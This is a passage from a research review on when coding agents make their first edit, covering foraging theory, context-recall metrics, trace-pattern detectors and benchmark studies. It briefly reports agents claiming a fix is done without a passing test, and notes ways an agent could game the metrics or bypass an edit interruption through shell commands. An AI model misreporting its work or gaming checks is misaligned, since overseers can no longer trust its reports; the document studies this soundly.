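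*Can information foraging pick the fix?* tested whether scent could predict where programmers should go, rather than where they do go. Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues compared over 200 bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects with the files that developers had changed to resolve them, and found that scent could narrow down the right places quite well.

PFIS also treats the bug report as a fixed goal, although a programmer's goals change during a task. *Reactive Information Foraging* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) tested tools that recommended where to look next. Combining words with code structure improved the recommendations, but the pattern of which recommendations programmers found useful suggested that their goals were changing quickly. Projects also often contain several similar versions of the same thing, and *PFIS-V* (Srinivasa Ragavan, Pandya and colleagues,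 2020) added these to the model.

None of these studies tested the marginal value theorem on programmers. PFIS has no rule for how long someone should stay in a file, so its successes are much better evidence of how people choose where to go than of when they leave.

### Expecting too much from the next file

Developers choose which links to follow based on the value and effort they expect, but they often overestimate the value and underestimate the effort. Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, found that over half of developers' navigation choices produced less value than they had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort.

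This doesn't have to mean that developers are careless or generally optimistic. If they were as likely to overrate a link as to underrate it, up to half of their choices would still disappoint them. People also pick the link that looks best, and it can look best because they have overrated it, so even someone who judges files correctly on average can be disappointed by the ones they open.

A searcher who overestimates the value of other files, or underestimates the time it takes to reach them, will leave the current file too soon. In the worked example, a developer who thinks the next module is half a minute away, when it is really two minutes away, leaves after one minute and averages 1.33 facts a minute. This is only 11% below the best possible rate of 1.5, despite the fourfold error, but a developer who repeatedly opens useless files could fall much further below it.

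These errors don't directly explain premature edits, because a developer who expects too much from the next file has a reason to keep looking. After opening several disappointing files, the developer might stop reading, but the percentages alone don't show how often that happens.

### Can scent replace hypotheses?

Earlier theories explained debugging by what programmers have in mind. In Brooks's 1983 theory, programmers start with a broad hypothesis about how a program works, then form narrower ones until they can check one against particular lines of code. Lawrance and colleagues argue that a model can predict where programmers will go in the code without including their hypotheses. Their reason is partly practical, since a software tool has access to the bug report and the code but not to a programmer's thoughts.

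They found some support for this in what their ten programmers said while working. All ten talked about scent more than hypotheses, and overall they mentioned it roughly four times as often. Some formed only one or two new hypotheses per task. The text of the bug report also predicted the programmers' next move better than the words of their hypotheses did.

However, the comparison is biased toward scent. The researchers acknowledge that people may find it easier to talk about scent because it relates to something on the screen. They also counted a remark as a hypothesis only if it was clearly about where the bug was or how to fix it. If a programmer had an unspoken theory and said only that a file looked promising, the remark counted as scent. Spoken hypotheses were also hard for a word-matching program to use because people say things like "Where is that?" Even if those words led to a poor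 prediction, the idea behind them may still have had an influence.

The 2008 study gives a better reason to keep hypotheses in the explanation. Lawrance and colleagues had assumed that programmers form hypotheses whose words resemble those in the bug report. In the four sessions they examined, two programmers working on the bug had specific hypotheses within about five minutes, while two working on the missing feature took 23 and 29 minutes. PFIS also predicted movement much better on the bug than on the missing feature. PFIS may work best when the report already contains most of the programmer's hypothesis, though four sessions are too few to confirm this.

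Scent also depends on what a person is looking for. This may be why one developer in Robillard and colleagues' study moved on from a relevant method even though the word "Autosave" was in view.

Hypotheses matter most once a programmer starts to change code. Lawrance and colleagues examined two participants' sessions in more detail and found that 76 of the participants' 101 remarks about hypotheses came while they were working out a fix. One participant spent about 15 minutes writing new code, decided the approach was wrong, deleted most of the code, and ran out of time on his second attempt. He had already found a place to work, so better scent would probably not have helped. Scent can roughly predict where programmers look without reference to their hypotheses, but it doesn't explain why they make a particular edit.

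### Leaving a file and stopping the search

The marginal value theorem covers when to leave one place for another, but not when to stop looking and act. A developer who followed it in the worked example would go from module to module, collecting 1.5 facts a minute, and never edit anything. The theorem suits an animal trying to eat as much as it can, whereas a developer collects facts to make a correct edit. The formula for R includes neither the chance that the edit will be wrong nor the harm a wrong edit would do.

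Pirolli and Card also built a model that works backward from a deadline to find the best action at each moment. Early on, a Scatter/Gather user does best to narrow the collection by regrouping clusters, and later to go through titles and save the relevant ones. This looks a little like the switch from exploring code to editing it, but the user is still gathering documents when the deadline arrives, and the deadline is set outside the model.

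The worked example also treats every fact as equally valuable. The developer leaves behind 1.5 of the 7.5 facts that four minutes would have yielded when travel takes two minutes, and 3.5 when it takes half a minute. A coding agent can open any file whose path it knows with a single tool call, so under the same rule it would skim many files and read few closely. Skimming is efficient only if the facts the agent skips are no more important than the ones it finds. In Django's `floatformat` filter, the calculation that later crashed was in the same function as the edit, and more facts from other files would not have made up for missing it.

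Lawrance and colleagues suggest that programmers in large projects knowingly risk an incorrect fix by understanding only part of the code. Information foraging theory explains why they would read selectively, but it gives no way to tell when the risk is too large. Production bias, the pull toward getting the job done, could make them stop looking too soon even if they had left every file at the right time.

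## How can premature action be measured?

Whether an edit is premature depends on the value of code the agent never opened, so researchers can't measure it directly. Instead they use proxies, such as how soon an agent edits, how much it reads first, and how much of the relevant code it has seen. These are easy to calculate from a trajectory, but an agent can score well on any of them without understanding the code.

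### An invented run

Most of the measures are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug in ten steps:

1. Search the project for a word from the bug report.
2. Read `a.py`.
3. Read a test file.
4. Edit `a.py`.
5. Run the tests.
6. Read `b.py`.
7. Edit `b.py`.
8. Edit `c.py` without having read it.
9. Run the tests again, which pass.
10. Submit.

A correct fix changes `a.py` and `b.py`. The code in `b.py` calls a function in `d.py`, and an agent can't edit `b.py` safely without knowing what that function does. The relevant files are therefore `a.py`, `b.py` and `d.py`. The agent never opened `d.py`, and it had no good reason to change `c.py`.

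| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the first edit | Step 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Opening edit intensity | 3 edits in the first 10 steps | 30% |
| Reads per edit | 3 reads ÷ 3 edits | 1.0 |
| Edits to unread files | 1 of 3 edits | 33% |
| File recall at the first edit | 1 of 3 relevant files | 33% |
| File recall at the end | 2 of 3 relevant files | 67% |

### Counting steps, reads and edits

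Researchers can report the position of the first edit as a step number or as a fraction of the run. The fraction also depends on what the agent does after that edit. If an agent first edits at step 4 of a 10-step run, the edit comes 40% of the way through. If it had spent ten more steps running tests before submitting, the figure would be 20%, although it had read just as much before editing. The step number avoids this problem, but it depends on how much an agent does in each step. One agent may print five files with a single command, while another takes five steps to read them.

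The number of steps before an agent's first edit doesn't show whether it gathered enough context. The agent could have spent those steps listing folders or reading irrelevant files. An early edit can be well informed if the bug report names the faulty line.

Opening edit intensity is the share of an agent's first ten steps that it spends editing. Mehtiyev and Assunção, who call it "opening patch intensity", found that agents with lower intensity and later first edits resolved more tasks (rank correlations of −0.78 and 0.68 across 19 agents). Unlike the position of the first edit, opening edit intensity can distinguish an agent that makes one early change and goes back to reading from one that keeps editing. But it doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so an agent that read seven files and then made three edits would score 30%, the same as the agent in the invented run.

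The measure also partly reflects how well an agent uses its tools. Mehtiyev and Assunção's rules count an edit as patching even if it causes a syntax error, so an agent that needs four attempts to write one valid line looks hastier than one that gets it right the first time.

Reads per edit is the number of reads divided by the number of edits over the whole run, so reads that come too late count as much as reads that come in time. An agent that edited three files without reading anything first, then read three files to find out what it had broken, would also score 1.0. The ratio also depends on what counts as a read. If the search in step 1 counts, because search results show lines of code, the invented run scores 1.33. An agent can also raise its ratio by reading the same file repeatedly.

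The share of edits to unread files is the easiest of these measures to interpret, and the only one that flags the change to `c.py`. Some of these edits are sensible, however, such as when an agent renames a function across thirty files without opening each one. The measure also misses the more common problem of an agent that opened the right file but not the right part of it, or that no longer has the file in its context. A harness could bring the share to zero by refusing edits to unopened files, but an agent could satisfy that rule by reading one line of each file.

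### How much of the relevant code has the agent seen?

Recall and precision compare what the agent saw with what it needed to see. If G is the set of relevant items and S is the set of items the agent saw, then

recall = |G ∩ S| / |G|

precision = |G ∩ S| / |S|

where G ∩ S contains the items in both sets and the bars mean "the number of items in". The items can be files, functions or lines.

| Level | Recall | Precision |
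|---|---|---|
| File | Relevant files opened ÷ all relevant files | Relevant files opened ÷ all files opened |
| Function | Relevant functions displayed ÷ all relevant functions | Relevant functions displayed ÷ all functions displayed |
| Line | Relevant lines displayed ÷ all relevant lines | Relevant lines displayed ÷ all lines displayed |

When the agent in the invented run made its first edit, it had opened two files, including one of the three relevant files. Its recall was therefore 1/3 and its precision 1/2. By the end of the run, both were 2/3.

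The finer levels are stricter. Suppose the relevant part of `a.py` is lines 101 to 150 and the agent displayed lines 91 to 130. It gets full credit for the file, but it saw only 30 of the 50 relevant lines, so its line recall is 0.6. Its line precision is 0.75, because 30 of the 40 lines it displayed were relevant.

Someone has to decide which code is relevant, and there are two main ways to do this. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, count only the files and functions that the reference patch changes, which average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions per task. A program can extract this set automatically. In *ContextBench* (2026), experts start from the reference patch and trace what the changed code depends on. Their sets average about 4 files, 20 functions or classes and 460 lines per task. (The benchmark deliberately uses difficult tasks, so the definition accounts for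 only part of the difference.)

The choice changes the result of the invented run:

| Relevant files | Recall at the first edit | Recall at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by the reference patch: `a.py`, `b.py` | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Traced by experts: `a.py`, `b.py`, `d.py` | 1/3 | 2/3 |

By the first definition, the agent ends with perfect recall, even though it changed `b.py` without looking at the function that `b.py` calls. In Sam-Bodden's terms, the reference patch identifies the code an agent has to find, but not everything the agent needs to know to act. Recall has the same problem with the `floatformat` bug, since any agent that displayed the function would get full function recall, even if it repeated the mistake in Django's own fix.

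Kim and colleagues chose the narrow set so that low precision would clearly mean that an agent had looked beyond what the patch required. They also tried adding code one function call away from the patch, which made the set 11.7 times larger. The models kept the same ranking by recall, but many more failures then looked like failures to find the right files. This is a good reason not to add every neighboring function automatically, but the dependencies chosen by experts are a better guide to whether an agent knew enough.

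Both definitions start from one accepted fix, so they can penalize an agent that solves the problem by changing different code. This may not happen often. In 350 tasks that at least two models solved, Kim and colleagues found that the successful patches changed exactly the same functions 93.7% of the time. However, tasks that several models can solve tend to be easier. *ContextBench* compared the relevant code for two equivalent fixes in each of 82 tasks and found an average overlap of 95%. Fixes that take different approaches could overlap much less.

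The timing of an agent's reading matters as much as its coverage when measuring premature action. Kim and colleagues calculate recall over the whole run, so an agent can edit first, read the relevant code afterward and still get a perfect score. *ContextBench* also measures how early an agent finds the relevant code and how much of that code it rereads or later drops.

Even recall at the first edit can be misleading. Some agents read and edit one file at a time, so they will have low recall at their first edit on any task that involves several files. In the invented run, the agent may have known everything it needed to change `a.py`, and made its careless edits later, in `b.py` and `c.py`. To detect those edits, researchers would need to know which code each edit depended on, but both studies define relevant code for the task as a whole.

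An agent can reach perfect recall by printing every file in a small project, but its precision would be very low, so studies usually report both. *ContextBench* warns against treating low precision as a strict penalty, since code outside the experts' set can still be helpful. Neither number measures whether the model understood the code it displayed. One developer in Robillard and colleagues' study scrolled past `propertiesChanged`, and recall would have counted it as found. Kim and colleagues warn that developers could tune agents to visit the same code as the reference patch without making them any better at solving problems.

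### Looking for bad habits

Some researchers look for suspicious patterns in the order of an agent's actions. TraceProbe, a tool presented in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026), does this with fixed rules. It sorts each action into one of nine types, such as reading a file, writing to one, searching or running a command. It also labels each action's effect, such as whether an edit survived to the end of the run.

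Shu and colleagues collected 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, running each of the 500 tasks once in each of five setups. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), GPT-5.4 in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 in the open-source harness OpenCode. The table lists some of the patterns they looked for and the share of runs that contained each.

| Pattern | Rule | Resolved runs | Failed runs |
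|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least 10 searches or reads in a row, with no edit or test run | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Re-read churn | Same file read at least 3 times within 10 actions, with no edit to it in between | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Fruitless exploration | At least 5 reads of code, including at least 4 files the agent never works on later | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| No structured plan | At least 5 edits with no earlier use of a planning tool | 9.1% | 13.3% |
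| Unsupported claim of completion | Final message includes a word such as "fixed", with no successful test after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The invented run contains none of these patterns. Its longest series of searches and reads is three steps, it has too few edits for the planning rule, and the agent ran tests successfully after its last edit. None of TraceProbe's rules checks whether an agent has read a file before editing it.

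Most of the rules flag disorder or too much searching, so they are better at detecting agents that edit too late than agents that edit too early. Reading ten files before the first edit counts as a search loop, even if all ten are relevant. "Fruitless exploration" can include reading a function's callers and leaving them alone because they need no changes, though checking them is a sensible way to avoid a premature edit.

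Search loops were more common in failed runs, but they also became more common as tasks got harder. They appeared in 34.2% of runs on tasks that people estimated would take under 15 minutes and 67.6% of runs on tasks estimated at over an hour. Shu and colleagues therefore treat search loops as a sign of difficulty, not a cause of failure. The odds of a search loop in resolved runs were 0.55 times those in failed runs on SWE-bench Verified and 0.64 times on 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

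The planning rule comes closest to measuring premature action, but its results depend heavily on the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rule in 49.6% of runs in Claude Code and 0.4% in OpenCode, with similar resolve rates. The difference is much more likely to come from how the two harnesses use their planning tools than from how much the model thought before it edited. An agent can also satisfy the rule by writing a useless to-do list, and it can avoid being flagged for a search loop by running any test after every ninth read.

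TraceProbe can also compare a run with a successful run on the same task, or with the files that the reference patch changes. This comparison would flag the edit to `c.py` as "scope drift" because the file is outside the expected set, even if the agent had studied `c.py` carefully first. If the agent had read `d.py`, as it should have, TraceProbe would have labeled that read "off-anchor", meaning outside the files that the reference patch changes.

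Runs often differ from a successful run for reasons other than premature action. When Shu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's runs in OpenCode with successful runs of the same model in Codex, the choice of files differed noticeably in 93% of comparisons. For Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode and Claude Code, it differed noticeably in only 18.6%.

TraceProbe also records when an agent first reads a file that the reference patch changes and when it first edits one. In the invented run, these are steps 2 and 4. The first read barely helps compare agents, because in every setup they reached such a file in at least 97.8% of tasks, usually within two steps. TraceProbe may be less reliable at recognizing successful tests. It found a passing test or similar check in at most 4.4% of tasks in any setup, although about 38% of runs included a test or similar check near the end. Either nearly all of those checks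 failed or the tool's rules didn't recognize a pass.

### Proposing changes when asked to explain

A model may suggest changes to code before it understands how the code works, even when a user has only asked a question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "edit bias" in *RepoProbe*. They collected 500 questions from GitHub Discussions, the forums attached to software projects on the website GitHub. The questions covered 50 projects in 15 programming languages. Twenty models explored the projects in Claude Code and wrote answers.

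A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each answer out of ten against a checklist, with nine points for technical facts from an answer the project's community had accepted and one for clarity. Gemini 3 Flash then sorted the answers from some leading models that scored below 60% into five kinds of failure. Edit bias accounted for 10.4% of these answers from GPT-5.2, 13.0% from Claude and 24.0% from Gemini 3 Pro, or 15.8% on average. Misinterpreting the code was about twice as common, at 32.7%, and failing to find the relevant files accounted for 18.9%.

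These are shares of poor answers, not of all answers, so they don't show how often a model has edit bias. Yang and colleagues checked by hand the answers that Gemini had labeled as edit bias, which could remove false positives. But they don't report a similar check for cases Gemini missed.

Their main example is also less clear than the definition. A user of adk-python got an error on Windows when the software tried to create a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut to a file. The user asked whether the developers could add a setting for where to save the logs. GPT-5.2 explained how to add one, but this would not have prevented the error, because creating symbolic links on Windows requires special permission. The accepted solution was to copy the file instead. GPT-5.2 had misunderstood the problem, but the user had asked for a code change and the correct answer was also a code change.

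A model could eliminate its edit bias by never suggesting code, but its vague answers would then count as a different kind of failure. RepoProbe scores written answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about when agents edit files. The experiment described earlier, which used bug reports about already-fixed code, is a more direct test because those agents could change the code and often did so unnecessarily.

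### When did the agent actually change a file?

Measures based on the first edit work only if researchers can find that edit. Agents often have a dedicated editing tool, whose use is easy to spot in a trajectory, but most can also change files through the shell, the command line where they run programs. For example, `sed -i` replaces text in a file, `cp` can overwrite one file with another, and a short Python script can make any edit to a file.

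Suppose the agent in the invented run had edited `a.py` with `sed -i` and used the editing tool for its other two changes. A researcher who counted only edits made with the editing tool would place the first edit at step 7 instead of step 4. The agent would then look more careful than it was, with 1.5 reads per edit instead of 1.0 and a recall at the first edit of 2/3 instead of 1/3.

Researchers can also undercount how much an agent reads if they count only its calls to dedicated reading and searching tools. Shu and colleagues found that agents used shell commands such as `cat` or `grep` in 15% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 33.6% on SWE-bench Pro, even though the harness offered dedicated tools for reading and searching.

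In *Before the First Edit*, Thupakula (2026) tested how well different rules detect code changes. Thupakula ran 13 actions on each of three Python projects. The actions included successful and failed edits, shell commands, and commands that looked like edits but changed nothing. Thupakula calculated a hash of every Python file before and after each action. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the contents do. Of the 39 runs, 24 changed the project's source code.

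| Rule for detecting an edit | Real changes detected (of 24) | False alarms (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Any request to the editing tool | 3 | 6 |
| Editing tool or a listed shell command | 9 | 9 |
| Any request to any tool | 24 | 15 |
| File hashes before and after | 24 | 0 |

Thupakula deliberately chose difficult cases, so these numbers don't measure how often the rules fail in practice. The results still show why a longer list of commands is a poor solution. The list detected only 6 of the 21 changes made through the shell, and it gave false alarms for commands that rewrote a file with identical contents. Error codes were unreliable too, since one command reported failure after changing a file. Hashes avoid these problems, but they reveal a change only after it has happened. To interrupt an agent before its first edit, a harness still has to guess which requests will change a file.

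Thupakula then tested such interruptions in live runs. When a request matched the rule, the harness held it back, asked the same model for a short plan, and let the agent choose its next action with the plan in context. The first two experiments compared four rules, the narrowest matching only editing-tool requests and the broadest matching every request. The third compared only those two.

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Runs that changed Python code | Tasks with changes |
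|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23 | 92 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30 | 240 | 13 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 19 | 76 | 15 | 7 |

The plan arrived before the first change in all 51 runs that changed code. All of those first changes used the editing tool, so the runs did not test whether an agent could avoid the interruption by using the shell. The models were also small and weak, and the second and third experiments missed Thupakula's target of 20 runs with changes. One agent replaced a 662-line file with eight lines, which hashing correctly recorded as a change even though it was not a fix.

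Published runs from stronger agents show that the problem with the shell occurs in practice. Thupakula examined 500 runs of PAUSE, the system that interrupts agents at their first edit, in a harness called Pi. PAUSE never triggered in 239 of them, yet 136 of those runs ended with changes to existing Python files. In 125 of the 136, the agent got an error for sending the editing tool a request in the wrong format. In 90, a failed editing request came before a shell command that appeared to write to the same file. On one Django task, for example, the agent failed three times to edit a file, then ran two `sed -i` commands on it, and the final patch changed that file.

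Thupakula could confirm the effect of the shell command in only seven runs, where the agent happened to read the same part of the file with the same command immediately before and after, and got different text. The other runs probably also contain many real changes, but the published trajectories don't include the files' contents after each step.

Researchers also have to decide which files count as source code. In 19 runs on pytest, a testing tool, PAUSE did not trigger even though agents using the SWE-agent harness edited files in `src/_pytest/` with the editing tool. An unused passage in the PAUSE paper's source text lists folders to watch, including `pytest/` but not `src/_pytest/`. That omission would explain the missed edits, but Thupakula could not confirm that PAUSE used this list.

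Thupakula recommends that harnesses record, in one sequence, each requested action, any guidance they deliver, and the state of the files before and after the action. These records would still be imperfect. The file hashes in Thupakula's own experiments covered only regular Python files, and they would miss a change that a command made and then undid before it finished. Hashes also don't show whether an edit was an attempted fix or exploratory, such as a temporary line that prints a value. Most published trajectories lack even these records, so the first edit researchers report is usually the first one their rules could recognize.

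## When do agents make their first edit, and do those that wait succeed more often?

On benchmarks, coding agents usually do a lot of work before they change any source code. *PAUSE* analyzes 500 recorded runs of Qwen3-coder, an open model from Alibaba, on SWE-bench Verified. The agent asked to edit a source file in 476 of them, and the median first request came 60% of the way through the run. Four-fifths of the first requests came in the second half. Before that first request, the agent mostly ran commands, and 31% of its actions were file reads. The researchers chose to interrupt agents with a plan at this point because the agents had already investigated so much.

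The analysis counts only requests to the file editor, so it would miss shell edits, which Thupakula found signs of in other runs. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) avoided this problem in *Termination Lag* by recording how the project's files differed from the original after every step. Qwen3-Coder's median first edit came at step 30 and its median successful run lasted 48 steps, which again puts the first edit about 60% of the way through. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but their agreement suggests that missed shell edits did not distort the 60% figure much.

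### Step numbers and fractions

Cim and colleagues ran five models in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and tested every version of the code that each run produced. The agents never saw the results. The table includes only runs that produced a correct patch at some point, and only the four models for which Cim and colleagues reported when the first edit happened. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

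| Model | Benchmark | Median step of first edit | First edit already correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 9 | 80% |
| Seed-OSS | Pro | 17 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 30 | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 34 | 66% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 36 | 70% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 45 | 48% |

GPT-6 Luna, the only late-2026 commercial model in the table, makes its first edit much sooner than the open models, but that edit is correct about as often as Qwen3-Coder's on the same benchmark. Memorization may partly explain this, since OpenAI found that frontier models could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table shows that nine steps can be enough, but it can't show how often an early edit leads to failure because it excludes runs that never reached a correct patch.

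Two agents can rank in opposite orders depending on whether their first edit is measured by step number or by fraction of the run. On SWE-bench Verified, Laguna-XS.2 first edits at step 36, later than Qwen3-Coder at step 30. But Laguna's median successful run lasts 95 steps, so its first edit comes less than 40% of the way through, compared with 60% for Qwen3-Coder. The difference arises because Laguna takes a median of 57 more steps after its first correct patch, while Qwen3-Coder takes 16. Cim and colleagues found that agents spend most of these extra steps running tests and looking around the project.

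The same thing happens with two better-known models. nilenso's blog post *Trajectory shapes* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks each, using runs from October 2025 in the SWE-agent harness. Sonnet starts editing about 35% of the way through a run and GPT-5 at about 50%, but their first edits fall near steps 27 and 30. The step counts are close because Sonnet's runs are longer, averaging 77.5 steps compared with 59.5 for GPT-5.

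GPT-5 spends 61% of its steps reading, searching and reproducing the bug, compared with 49% for Sonnet. Sonnet takes about three steps to check its work for every edit, while GPT-5 takes one checking step for every three edits and does no checking in around 40% of its runs. The post describes Claude as starting to edit early and working things out as it goes, and GPT as reading first and trying to get the change right in one go.

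Instructions may also affect when agents start editing. nilenso analyzed sessions that Mario Zechner published from his work on the Pi harness. Zechner opens each session by telling the agent to read all the related files in full and propose a fix without implementing it. In those sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 start editing 47% of the way through and GPT-5.4 starts at 63%, later than their predecessors did on the benchmark. Counted in steps, however, the first edits come earlier, at about steps 15 and 26, because the sessions are much shorter. The comparison can't isolate the effect of Zechner's instruction because the models, harness and tasks also differed, and he intervened during the sessions.

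### Do patient agents resolve more tasks?

Mehtiyev and Assunção made the largest comparison, using 9,374 runs from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. The runs cover 19 agents built from 8 harnesses and 14 models, and nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks. They used fixed rules to sort each step into one of 13 types based on the command and its result, so an edit that caused a syntax error counted separately from a clean one.

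Agents that made their first edit later tended to resolve more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), and those with higher opening edit intensity tended to resolve fewer (−0.78). At the extremes, Claude 3 Opus made its first edit at step 0 and resolved 15% of tasks, while an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average and resolved nearly 80%.

Two runs on a bug in astropy, an astronomy library, illustrate the pattern. Both took 32 steps. Kimi K2, running in the CodeSweep harness, browsed files first and got a test to pass after several failed fixes. GPT-4, running in SWE-agent, began editing almost immediately, hit a runtime error, and alternated between edits and errors until the run ended.

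GPT-4 is also a much weaker model, so waiting might not have helped it. The four agents with the lowest resolve rates all combine SWE-agent with a model from 2023 or 2024, while the top-ranked agents use models from 2025. If newer models both read for longer and write better fixes, the correlation would appear even if the extra reading had no effect.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's other results make this explanation more plausible. Switching models within SWE-agent changed the resolve rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Moving Claude 4 Sonnet from SWE-agent to OpenHands changed it by only 3.8 points, although OpenHands has a system prompt 16 times as long, with explicit phases for exploration and analysis. Two agents that both ran Claude Opus 4.5 had the same outcome on 93% of tasks. The model strongly affects the outcome, and it probably affects the timing of the first edit too.

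The correlation is also based on 19 data points, not 9,374, because each agent contributes one average. A rough 95% confidence interval around 0.68 runs from 0.33 to 0.87, and the real uncertainty is larger because several of the agents share a model or a harness.

Like waiting to edit, spending a larger share of steps on tests and other checks went with resolving more tasks (a correlation of 0.50). In a striking exception, an agent running ByteDance's Doubao model spent only 0.1% of its steps on checks and still resolved 78% of tasks.

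A better test would run one model on one task many times and compare the runs in which it edited early with those in which it edited late. Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't make this comparison because they had only one run per agent and task. Even in such a test, an agent might edit late because it was confused.

Comparisons between newer models don't show whether waiting helps. In nilenso's data, GPT-5 read more before editing than Sonnet 4.5 but resolved fewer tasks, 36.3% against 43.7%. However, about 20% of GPT-5's steps were failed tool calls, often because it called an editing tool that exists in Codex but not in SWE-agent. In Cim and colleagues' data, Laguna edited later than Qwen3-Coder and resolved more of SWE-bench Verified, 56.0% against 43.8%. But Laguna also had a budget of 250 steps instead of 100, and twice as much room for context.

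Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a system could monitor the first ten steps and flag runs that start editing too soon. This might have worked on the agents they studied, but at least half of GPT-6 Luna's runs that produce a correct patch include an edit within the first ten steps.

### The ten-step window

Mehtiyev and Assunção also conclude that agents don't adapt to the task. They plotted the timing of the first edit against the number of lines in the reference patch, and each agent's curve was flat. Claude 3 Opus first edited at step 0 on both small and large tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited until step 9.5 on both.

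The way they measured timing could have produced the flat lines for the strong agents. They looked at only the first ten steps of each run, and they don't explain how they scored a run with no edit in that window. If they counted it as ten or close to ten, an agent that nearly always waits longer would average just below ten, as the strong agents do, whether its first edits came at step 12 or step 40.

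Other data make a cap of this kind likely. Claude 4 Sonnet's median run in OpenHands lasts about 60 steps, so an edit at step 9.5 would come only a sixth of the way through. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, makes its first edit near step 27 on harder tasks, and Qwen3-Coder makes its first at step 30 in the same harness. Cim and colleagues' results also suggest that agents adapt to harder tasks. Both models they ran on two benchmarks edited later on SWE-bench Multilingual, where they resolved fewer tasks, though the different programming languages could also explain the delay. A ten-step window would have hidden this change completely.

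A cap would also affect the main correlation by bunching the strong agents just below step ten. The 0.68 would then mostly reflect the difference between agents that edit almost at once and agents that don't. It would provide very little evidence about whether waiting until step 40 is better than waiting until step 15.

The other end of the scale also looks odd. Claude 3 Opus supposedly made its first edit at step 0 on every task, before opening any file. More likely, some of these edits created new scripts for reproducing the bug. GPT-4's run on the `floatformat` bug, for example, began by creating a file. Mehtiyev and Assunção put reproduction scripts in a separate category, but they identify them partly by name and might have missed some. If so, the weakest agents may have been less hasty than they appear.

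### Why failed runs look longer

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones. This is the opposite of what might be expected if waiting to edit helps. They suggested that stopping runs early could save computation on attempts that would fail anyway.

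Mehtiyev and Assunção saw the same pattern in all 19 of their agents, with failed runs 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. The pattern reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents resolved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, a difference of about 11%. Successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

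Both results can be true at once. Suppose two agents each attempt ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. The stronger agent takes 40 steps on each easy task and 60 on each hard one, and solves all the easy tasks and half the hard ones. The weaker agent takes 30 steps on each easy task and 50 on each hard one, and solves half the easy tasks and none of the hard ones.

| Comparison | Average steps, successful runs | Average steps, failed runs |
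|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent, all tasks | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| Weaker agent, all tasks | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| Easy tasks that only one agent solved | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Hard tasks that only one agent solved | 60.0 | 50.0 |

Each agent's failed runs are longer because most of them are on hard tasks, which take more steps whatever the outcome. On any one task, the successful run is longer because it comes from the stronger agent, which takes more steps on every task. The number of steps has no effect on success in this example.

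Majgaonkar and colleagues didn't control for task difficulty, so their result doesn't show that length makes runs fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção's reversal compares different agents, so it doesn't show that extra steps help. Total length is also a poor measure of how long an agent waits before editing, because in Cim and colleagues' main experiments, between 35% and 60% of a typical successful run came after the agent had produced a correct patch.

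Individual runs show more clearly that waiting can help or hurt. Majgaonkar and colleagues examined some tasks that only one of their three agents solved. One involved Django's handling of fields with a fixed set of choices. Prometheus, an agent designed to gather context about the whole codebase, recognized how such problems are usually solved in Django and made a small change that worked. SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug, but misjudged where it lay and wrote increasingly complicated fixes.

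On another task, pylint was checking files that the user had told it to ignore. Prometheus correctly worked out that pylint applied the filter too late, and planned a fix. It then kept gathering context about pylint's configuration options until it reached a limit built into the harness, and never wrote a patch. OpenHands solved the task with one large edit. Prometheus ran on different models from the other two agents, so its design may not explain either result. But once Prometheus had a plan for pylint, it would probably have learned more from trying an edit than from reading on.

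### Everyday use

Benchmark runs begin with a complete task and end without help from a person, while everyday sessions are more broken up. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analyzed a sample of 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. They divided each session into turns, each made up of one user message and everything the agent does in response. The median turn contains four tool calls, and the median session has three turns.

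Liu and colleagues grouped the turns by which tools the agent used and how many model calls it made. In 30.5% of turns, the agent made a long series of reads and searches, and in another 13.2% it mostly read in shorter cycles. In 19.0%, it combined reading with editing and building the program.

This doesn't show that Copilot reads enough before it edits. A user may have asked only for an explanation, or may have wanted to approve a plan before the agent changed anything, and the edit would then come in a later turn. The data contain no code and no record of which files the agent opened, and they don't show whether the changes worked.

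*TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, provides a smaller but more detailed set of logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex up to June 2026. Claude Code's three most-used tools are a shell, a file reader and an editor. Codex's are two shell tools and an editor, so it presumably does much of its reading through the shell. The paper focuses on the cost of running agents and doesn't report when they first edit.

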